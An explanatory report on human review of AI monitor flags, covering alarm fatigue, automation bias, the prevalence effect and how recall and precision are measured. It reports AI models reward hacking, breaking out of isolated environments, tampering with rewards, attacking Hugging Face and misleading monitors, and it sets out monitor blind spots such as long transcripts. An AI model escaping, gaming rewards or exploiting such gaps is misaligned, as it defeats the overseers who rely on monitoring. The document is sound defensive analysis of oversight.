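If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the invented developer's 10,089 flags, twice the time assumed earlier, the work takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks. The reviewer finds a bad transcript about once every 19 hours. A colleague who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss all 90 bad transcripts.

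Real queues may be just as long. Mother Jones, citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models bypassed monitors and guardrails.

In the arithmetic so far, we assumed that reviewers judge flagged transcripts correctly. Researchers have described three ways working with alarms can make correct judgments less likely. Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly, or less often, after many alarms that needed no response. The prevalence effect means missing a target more often because it is rare. Automation bias means accepting a machine's verdict without checking it. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and laboratory search tasks, so it applies only indirectly to people who review AI agents.

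### Slower responses after many alarms

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They recorded 5,070 alarms over 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and warranted treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were nonactionable.

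The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to check on potentially critical alarms. They compared those times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: time to answer 75% | Ward: median response | Ward: time to answer 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
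| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses' median response time was ten times as long after the most alarms as after the fewest. On the ward, the median barely changed, and the delay was mainly in the slowest responses. The sample of 647 alarms, with only 85 in the bottom row, was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' illnesses. Bonafide and colleagues therefore say only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern.

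Many of the nonactionable alarms were accurate. In intensive care, 95.4% of heart-rate alarms reported the heart rate correctly, but only 1.0% called for any action. Reviewers might similarly learn to ignore an AI monitor with high precision if many of its flags correctly reported minor breaches that nobody intended to act on.

However, nurses can often tell which alarms matter. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that in a later study of 38 nurses and 100 children at the same hospital, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical. Nurses responded to those in about a minute on average. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a US government summary of the same study, gives a mean response time of over ten minutes for alarms in general. But a nurse knows the patient and may already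 expect trouble, while someone reviewing an unfamiliar agent's transcript may have only the flag to guide them.

Other hospital data show a much weaker effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. By their estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. They could not tell which alarms were false, and confirming an alarm doesn't show that anyone helped the patient.

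The total number of alarms may matter less than how many arrive together and how many are repeats. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.6 million electronic alerts. For each additional care reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance. Acceptance did not detectably vary with the number of appointments a clinician had. Acceptance of six new reminders also did not decline over time, as it would have if clinicians simply got used to them.

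The typical clinician in that study accepted almost none of the warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Ancker and colleagues did not check which warnings were right, so the low acceptance rate could reflect fatigue, good judgement or both. Studies of alarm fatigue are also hard to compare because researchers have no agreed definition of it, as Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*.

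### Missing what is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave 12 observers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

A person reviewing the invented developer's flags faces similar odds, because 0.9% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who missed 30% of the 90 bad transcripts would dismiss 27 of them, compared with about six at a miss rate of 7%. These numbers are only an illustration, because reading a transcript for ten minutes is very different from glancing at an image, but they show that precision affects reviewers' accuracy as well as their workload. If an automated filter raised precision to 13%, the prevalence effect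 would probably be weaker.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80 in the criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity) showed no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

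When misbehaviour is rare, it is partly sensible for reviewers to require stronger evidence before accepting a flag. But if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a reviewer who tries only to be right as often as possible will dismiss too many flags.

The average effect may be smaller than the meta-analysis suggests. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can indicate publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so the results give little direct evidence about rarer targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a different explanation, that people disengage from the task when targets are rare.

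Feedback makes the shift larger, because people who learn after every decision whether they were right are repeatedly told that nothing was there. Without feedback, people sorting borderline cases can shift the other way, including more cases in a category as clear examples become rare. Reviewing a flag involves both searching and sorting, so a reviewer who seldom hears how a case turned out might start to count trivial lapses as misbehaviour.

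Some kinds of misbehaviour may be even rarer. If nine of the invented developer's 90 correct flags concerned one unusual kind, it would make up only 0.09% of the queue. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

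### Accepting the machine's verdict

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to confirm a false flag because the monitor raised it, or to assume that an unflagged transcript is fine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

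| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers made up the suggestions and first built the readers' trust in them, so a real product might mislead people less.

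Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in an earlier study relied little on AI advice of any kind.

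A similar problem may have affected a review of AI agents' transcripts. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers checked 90 transcripts with the automatic labels visible. For 67 transcripts, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The automatic label for whether the agent's final answer was correct matched the human judgement in all 67 comparisons, but every comparison came from these one-step confirmations. The reviewer may have read each transcript carefully, but the perfect score is weak evidence that the labels were right.

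### Which way a reviewer leans

Alarm fatigue and the prevalence effect push reviewers towards dismissing flags, while automation bias pushes them towards accepting them. The studies above measured these effects separately, so any account of how they combine is partly inference. The monitor's track record probably matters most. Dratsch and colleagues first showed their participants ten correct suggestions, whereas the nurses in Philadelphia had heard mostly alarms that required no action.

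By that reasoning, someone reviewing the hypothetical monitor's flags would tend to dismiss them, because 99% are wrong. If further stages raised precision to 70%, the greater danger would be that reviewers came to trust the flags and confirmed the false 30% too.

Reviewers also check less when they believe errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with reviewers that seem to have been AI models. When told that 3% of drafts contained errors, though the true rate was 30%, they made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers told the true rate always checked something, and no wrong figures reached the client.

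People also defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026. A reviewer who can compare a quotation with the transcript in a minute is therefore in a better position to question a flag than one who would have to reconstruct a long task.

Automation bias can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a flag. If an investigating model reports that an apparent attack was an authorised test, a reviewer who trusts the model will close the case. Alarm fatigue makes this more likely.

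### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic has disclosed a case in which reviewers dismissed correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company checks its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise and earn rewards. A flawed environment may be impossible to solve honestly or let a model earn the reward by cheating. Automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training, and a person had to decide each flagged case.

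By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

Human reviewers had nevertheless dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how many correct flags they dismissed, when or why. Alarm fatigue is a plausible cause, given the backlog. The prevalence effect is a weaker explanation, because flaws in one environment out of ten are not very rare. The reviewers may also have lacked context, or disagreed with the monitor about what counted as a flaw.

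*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how a disagreement of that kind can make correct flags look false. AI judges checked answers against source passages and could flag any factual error, but the automatic labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one particular false claim. People reviewed 25 flags that counted as false positives under those labels and found that 22 had identified a different, real error, two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. A reviewer who checked a training environment only for cheating could similarly dismiss a correct flag about a broken task.

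To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control may have contributed to its real incidents, though it does not consider cheating in training the sole cause.

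Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. It needs both measures because stricter criteria slow reviewers down. If a new rule added five minutes to each of the invented developer's 9,999 correct dismissals, reviewers would need another 833 hours. They might look for ways around the rule unless the monitor also raised fewer false flags.

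Hospitals have tried a similar rule, which requires clinicians to give a reason before they override a serious alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes the rule as feasible in single-site studies. That is limited evidence, and clinicians can fall into entering the same phrase each time.

### What the common remedies achieve

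Hospitals can reduce alarms by changing the settings. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports a US study in which staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. The change cut nonactionable alarms by 43% without compromising patient safety. A 43% cut in the invented developer's false flags would save about 717 hours of review. But even if the monitor kept every correct flag, more than 98% of the remaining flags would be false, so reviewers would still have good reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

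Training can help people respond faster to the same number of alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, intensive care nurses who received a simple reminder responded about 15% to 23% faster. The study measured speed, though, and a reviewer of AI transcripts who responds faster can still misjudge them.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more repeated alerts were less likely to accept alerts, which indirectly supports grouping related flags. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert once all of a patient's blood tests were back, though this is a preference, not a measured benefit. For an AI monitor, grouping would turn 50 flags on one test file of fake passwords into a single case. But one mistaken dismissal would then close all 50, including any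 with a different cause.

A developer can also reorder the review queue without removing any alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* ranks alarms for human review and leaves the monitor's original decisions unchanged. This avoids automatically suppressing a correct flag, but someone still has to review the whole list.

Showing reviewers the evidence before the monitor's verdict should reduce automation bias, because they have to form their own view. There is little direct evidence for this. Showing them the machine's explanation is a different measure, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. A developer could test the effect of order by randomly assigning reviewers to see the verdict before or after the evidence. *DiscoveryAgent*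 (2026) uses a comparable design to test AI assistance, in which some machine-learning researchers look for errors in an AI-generated paper with the help of an audit agent, while others have only the paper and code.

Changing the question reviewers are asked may help less than it first appears. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target. When other researchers added a second step, asking whether that item really was the target, the effect came back. Asking a reviewer to mark the most suspicious action in a transcript might therefore improve the search, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether that action was misbehaviour.

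The evidence on second reviewers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. If two reviewers each independently missed 30% of the invented developer's 90 bad transcripts, both would miss about eight, compared with 27 for one reviewer alone. But the work would double to about 3,360 hours, and the benefit would shrink if both reviewers tended to miss the same transcripts.

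Planted cases have stronger experimental support. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of 250 trials. Students found more of the real targets when the experiment included 50 extra trials with feedback, all or half of which contained a T. False alarms did not detectably rise. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making people expect more targets, and mainly helped them find real ones that looked similar. Planted file deletions might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice altered logs.

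The invented developer would have to plant about 1,020 bad transcripts to make one flag in ten correct, and reading them would take another 170 hours. Airports in many countries do something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to scans of real bags.

Planted cases have not always worked so well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than double screening at improving sensitivity.

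### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk is a legal category that includes certain systems used in hiring and policing. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

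A monitor that only reads the transcripts of a developer's own agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category, but it might fall within it if it also evaluated the employees using those agents.

Making reviewers aware that an AI system can be wrong may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type, and then classified more without help. Warning them that the system could make mistakes made them less likely to adopt its bias. But Article 14 does not mention alarm fatigue or the prevalence effect, and a warning about unreliable output might make a tired reviewer even quicker to dismiss a correct flag.

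The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Simply approving the first person's decision would not count as separate verification.

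## How a monitor's reliability is measured

The invented developer's arithmetic assumes that someone already knows which 100 of its 1,000,000 transcripts are bad. A real developer has to estimate its monitor's recall, false positive rate and precision from samples. Each sampling method covers only some of the transcripts, so developers need several.

| Method | What happens | What it can estimate |
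|---|---|---|
| Labelled benchmark | The monitor reads a fixed set of records that people have already marked as bad or acceptable | Recall and false positive rate on that set |
| Planted transcripts | The developer adds known bad transcripts to ordinary traffic and counts how many reach a reviewer | Recall of the whole pipeline for that kind of behaviour |
| Blind review of flags | People judge a random sample of flags without seeing the monitor's reasons | Precision |
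| Random review of unflagged records | People read records that the monitor left alone | How much the monitor misses |
| Replay of a past incident | The current monitor reads the saved records of a known incident | Whether, and how soon, it would have flagged that incident |

### Benchmarks and planted transcripts

A labelled benchmark such as AutoMonitor-Bench is the easiest test to repeat, and developers can use it to compare monitors on the same records. But it measures recall on its own mix of bad behaviour, which may be easier or harder to detect than bad behaviour by the developer's agents.

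Serious misbehaviour is rare, so developers usually have to make their own examples of it. They can ask a model to write a transcript, give an agent a secret harmful task, train a model to misbehave, or have staff produce examples by hand. These examples may not closely resemble real misbehaviour. For instance, a model told to play a saboteur may describe its plans more openly than one that attempted sabotage without being told to.

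Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. After its four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic simulated the one involving Mythos 5. Two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after writing that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

Planting bad transcripts in ordinary traffic is a more complete test than running the monitor on them separately. A planted transcript has to get through every filter and summary before a person sees it, so the developer also learns how many the later stages discard. The reviewers shouldn't know which transcripts are planted, because they would probably read those more carefully.

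### Anthropic's April 2026 tests

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives test results for two offline monitors that the company used on internal work by its models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Both were versions of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads what an agent writes, including its reasoning, but not the prompts the agent receives.

| Records given to the first monitor | Share flagged |
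|---|---|
| Conversations with models that researchers had trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 |
| Conversations in which an agent pursues a hidden harmful task, selected for stealth | 96% |
| Conversations of that type, with direct discussion of the hidden task removed from the reasoning | 97% |
| Single outputs from a model told to act as if it were misaligned | 72% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |

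The 97% is reassuring because it suggests that the monitor doesn't depend on agents openly discussing the hidden task. The 72% is harder to compare with the other scores because the monitor has more chances to detect something in a long conversation than in a single output. The monitor also sometimes raised no flag on outputs in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted the monitor to catch the clear cases. A developer who considered a rejected idea acceptable would label those outputs differently and calculate a higher recall for the same monitor.

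The second monitor also reads the prompts. Anthropic first used a version that gave its verdict immediately, and later switched to one that reasons in writing first. Both versions could see the agent's reasoning.

| Records given to the second monitor | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that staff made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
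| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden task (69) | 70% | 93% |
| A difficult benchmark of 20 transcripts, run three times | 90% | 87% |
| The same benchmark, with a long harmless transcript added before each case | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Most recall scores rose when the monitor began to reason. A few fell, but the drops are small enough to be due to chance. The drop from six to five is one transcript, and the drop from 90% to 87% is about two judgements out of 60. The rise from 70% to 93% is more convincing, since the monitor caught about 64 of the 69 transcripts instead of 48. In separate red-teaming exercises, both versions caught many attempts to evade them, but neither reliably caught the most effective ones.

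The reasoning version also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. If the traffic figures are close to the false positive rates, the likelihood ratio for the hidden-task transcripts fell from about 230 (70% ÷ 0.3%) to 93 (93% ÷ 1%). The reasoning version misses fewer hidden tasks, but each of its flags is weaker evidence. That may be a good trade for a first stage, because later stages can remove false flags but cannot recover what the first stage missed.

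The benchmark scores also depend on transcript length. When a long harmless transcript was placed before each case, the reasoning version's recall fell from 87% to 63%. A developer whose agents work for many hours should therefore test the monitor on transcripts as long as those agents produce.

### Why flags on ordinary traffic only approximate false positives

Anthropic's 1.2% is the share of all monitored traffic that the first monitor flagged, and some of those flags may be correct. The false positive rate counts only acceptable records. The two are related as follows:

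share of traffic flagged = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When bad behaviour is very rare, the share of transcripts a monitor flags is close to its false positive rate. The invented monitor flags 10,089 of 1,000,000 transcripts, or 1.009%, and its false positive rate is 1%. But suppose 0.5% of Anthropic's traffic was bad and the monitor caught 90% of it. Correct flags would then make up 0.45 percentage points of the 1.2% of traffic flagged, the false positive rate would be about 0.75%, and 37.5% of the flags would be correct. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1% would be correct. The monitor flags 1.2% of traffic in both cases, so people have to read the flags to measure precision.

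The share of traffic a monitor flags is still an upper limit on its false positive rate for that traffic, as long as the monitor is more likely to flag a bad record than an acceptable one.

A monitor's flag rate also depends on which traffic it read. Anthropic's second monitor read a 25% sample of some agent work, 0.2% of other work in which agents used tools, and everything the first monitor had flagged. If the published 1% includes the records the first monitor flagged, it probably overstates the flag rate for ordinary work.

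The unit of measurement also matters, and Anthropic's table doesn't give one for traffic. If the first monitor's 1.2% is a rate per output, and errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 50 outputs has about a 45% chance of at least one flag. Comparing that 1.2% with a recall measured over whole conversations would then make the monitor look better than it is.

### How much five transcripts can show

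Anthropic also tested the second stage of its pipeline, which filters the second monitor's flags. It added the five transcripts from the internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the end. That is a recall of 80%, but from a very small sample.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recall values that are reasonably compatible with a result. When a pipeline finds four out of five cases, the interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. The pipeline would find four or more of the five only about 2.5% of the time if its true recall were 28%, and four or fewer about as rarely if it were 99.5%. The interval narrows slowly as the test gets larger.

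| Planted transcripts found | Measured recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |

Even the narrowest of these intervals accounts only for random sampling error. The calculation assumes the planted transcripts are a random sample of the bad behaviour the developer cares about. Five transcripts from one exercise are not a random sample, and 500 variations on those five would narrow the interval without testing anything new.

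A result also applies only to the version of the monitor that the developer tested. Anthropic says it regularly updates the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall, and that it did not run a similar test on the filters for its first monitor. Changes to the watched model can also affect recall. A technical error during the training of Mythos Preview exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning. If the error made the reasoning less revealing, an unchanged monitor that reads it could lose recall.

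Low recall on a single transcript matters less if an agent misbehaves repeatedly. With a recall of 28% and independent misses, a pipeline would catch at least one of ten bad transcripts 96% of the time. Anthropic relies partly on this argument. It calculates that a model that decided independently whether to act at each of many good opportunities would be more likely to act either never or at least twice than exactly once. But the misses may not be independent. When Anthropic later tested an offline monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning misled the monitor. A monitor misled once by such reasoning may be misled every time, in which case extra opportunities to catch the agent don't help much.

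### Blind review of flags

To measure precision, a developer draws a random sample of flags and has people decide which are correct. The sample must be random, or the estimate can be biased. For example, Anthropic's researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week that the pipeline has selected as the most concerning, and the share of these that are bad would probably overstate the precision of the pipeline's first-stage flags.

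The review should also be blind, meaning that reviewers see the transcript but not the monitor's verdict, score or explanation. One way to do this is to mix flagged transcripts with unflagged ones, so that a transcript's presence in the queue doesn't reveal the verdict. If reviewers know the verdict, automation bias could make the monitor look more precise than it is, and reviewers who expect false alarms could make it look less precise.

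Suppose the invented developer samples 300 of its 10,089 first-stage flags, and reviewers find that three are correct. At five minutes per flag, the review takes 25 hours. The measured precision is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. The developer can be confident that the great majority of its flags are false. But the interval allows for between about 20 and 290 correct flags in the full set, so the developer learns little about how much bad behaviour the monitor has found.

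Blind review can't measure recall, however many flags people read, because it never includes a bad transcript that the monitor missed.

### When the reviewers disagree

All of these measurements compare the monitor with a person's judgement, and careful people can judge the same transcript differently. Suppose the invented developer draws 200 of the flags that remain after its second stage, where precision is about 13%, and two people review each flag independently.

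| | Second reviewer: bad | Second reviewer: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: bad | 18 | 7 |
| First reviewer: acceptable | 7 | 168 |

The reviewers agree on 186 of the 200 flags, or 93%. That sounds high, but most of the agreement is on acceptable transcripts. Of the 32 that at least one reviewer called bad, they agree on only 18. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

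kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer called 12.5% of the flags bad, so they would agree on about 78% of them by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Measured precision is 9% if both reviewers must judge a flag correct and 16% if only one must. Reading more flags would narrow the confidence interval around each figure but wouldn't close the gap between them. To close it, the developer has to decide what its agents are allowed to do or give the reviewers the information they lack.

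Benchmarks can hide this problem by leaving out disputed cases, as AutoMonitor-Bench did with specification gaming. A high score then shows only that a monitor does well on the cases people find easiest to classify.

People may still disagree about whether a planted transcript deserves a flag, even though whoever made it knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. In a test of a different monitor, which watches training, Anthropic counted an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way as reward hacking. The attempt would have been a reward hack if it had succeeded, but the monitor described it as inefficient tool use. Anthropic scored this as a miss, although the monitor had reported the action and only the label differed.

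Opinions about a real incident can change too. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, after running experiments on the same transcripts, it had concluded that they showed misalignment. Someone using the July account might have scored a monitor's "misaligned" flag as a false positive, even though the September conclusion supported it.

### Looking for what the monitor missed

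The most direct way to find misses is to read a random sample of the records that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers find nothing bad, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the share of unflagged records that are bad. If that share is p, the chance of finding nothing bad in n random records is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the limit, p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Suppose the invented developer's reviewers read 3,000 of its unflagged transcripts, which takes 250 hours, and find nothing bad. The upper limit on the share of unflagged transcripts that are bad is then 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. Up to about 1,000 of the roughly one million unflagged transcripts may therefore be bad. The monitor caught 90 bad transcripts, so its recall could still be as low as 8% (90 out of 1,090).

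In the invented example only ten bad transcripts remain, but the developer would have to do a lot of reading to establish that. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, reviewers would have to read about 250,000 transcripts, which would take more than 20,000 hours.

The developer can improve its chances of finding misses by dividing the unflagged transcripts into groups and reading more from those where misses seem likely, such as transcripts that scored just below the threshold. If the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contained eight of the ten misses, a random 3,000 of them would include two or three on average. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer would have to weight each group's results by the group's size. It would still need a sample from the low-scoring group, because a monitor may give a low score to behaviour its designers didn't foresee.

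Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than anywhere else. If reviewers wrongly called one acceptable transcript in 200 bad, they would report about 15 misses in a sample of 3,000, when the expected number of real misses is 0.03. Someone therefore has to check every reported miss before the developer counts it. That check doesn't catch the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer judges a bad transcript acceptable.

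Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated behaviour tests. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches and other methods that didn't depend on a model's score, and they did not see many important misses. This is useful evidence against frequent failures, but it doesn't exclude rare ones. If they had spent 25 of those hours on random transcripts, at five minutes each, they would have read 300, and finding no misses would still not have ruled out misses in up to 1% of transcripts.

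OpenAI's random 5% sample of the activity that passes its first screen is much larger, because an AI reviewer reads it first. For the invented developer, a clean result from a 5% sample would lower the upper limit from about 1,000 remaining bad transcripts to about 60. That figure assumes the AI reviewer never misses anything. If it caught only half of the bad transcripts it read, the limit would double to about 120, and if it could not recognise a certain kind of bad behaviour, the sample would set no limit on that kind. OpenAI could check how often the reviewer misses bad transcripts by having people reread part of the sample. The sample also excludes work that skips the first screen, such as frontier reinforcement learning.

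### Replaying past incidents

A replay uses real misbehaviour, which avoids the problem of artificial examples. OpenAI has replayed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that the main cause was a highly capable research model, which the company used only internally, and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

OpenAI later ran the recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitoring system. According to NDTV Profit, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. The actual breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours later. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff enough time to step in. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

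The replay shows that the system would have recognised this sequence of events early. If it had failed, OpenAI would have known that its changes were inadequate. But passing is only weak evidence that the system would recognise new incidents.

The replay is a single success, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so it knew what the monitors needed to find. The replay also doesn't measure false positives, since a monitor that flagged every transcript would have caught the agents even sooner.

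A replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. The team might have acted within minutes, or the alert might have arrived at night among dozens of false ones. And OpenAI has to assume that the monitors were switched on, although they were off when the real incident began.

New failures often differ from the ones developers have already tested for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes novel failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and reports that the company used them to build new tests. Anthropic writes that its testing did not anticipate its own incidents, though it now covers them. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. These were tests of models, but designers of monitors face the same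 difficulty because they also learn mostly from past cases.

The escape that OpenAI's monitors caught during training in September is better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do, but it is still only one case. A developer learns about the live incidents its monitor catches but may never learn about the ones it misses, so a list of live successes makes recall look too high.

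Developers could learn more from replays by withholding some incidents from the people who build the monitor. After finishing the monitor, they would run it once on those incidents, then on similar acceptable work to count false flags. Anthropic already separates its data this way when it corrects a model's behaviour, using one set of observations to discover a problem, a second to try out solutions and a third for training.

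### Checking that the monitor is running

A monitor may raise no flags because nothing bad happened, because it missed what happened, or because it never received the records. Anthropic found a gap in the records reaching a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. This classifier looks for misuse by people, but any monitor could have the same fault.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon classifier did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people used these platforms to talk to the models and rate their answers, producing about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of flags to review.

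Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the people had written during that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

About 95% of the flags therefore came from internal teams and deliberate tests. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

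That conclusion seems reasonable, but the scan leaves some uncertainty. By the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts are compatible with up to about 10% of the red-teaming group being bad, or roughly 38 transcripts. The whole group can't be assumed safe, because Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its contractors. The scan's recall also matters, because reading the flagged transcripts thoroughly can't reveal harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

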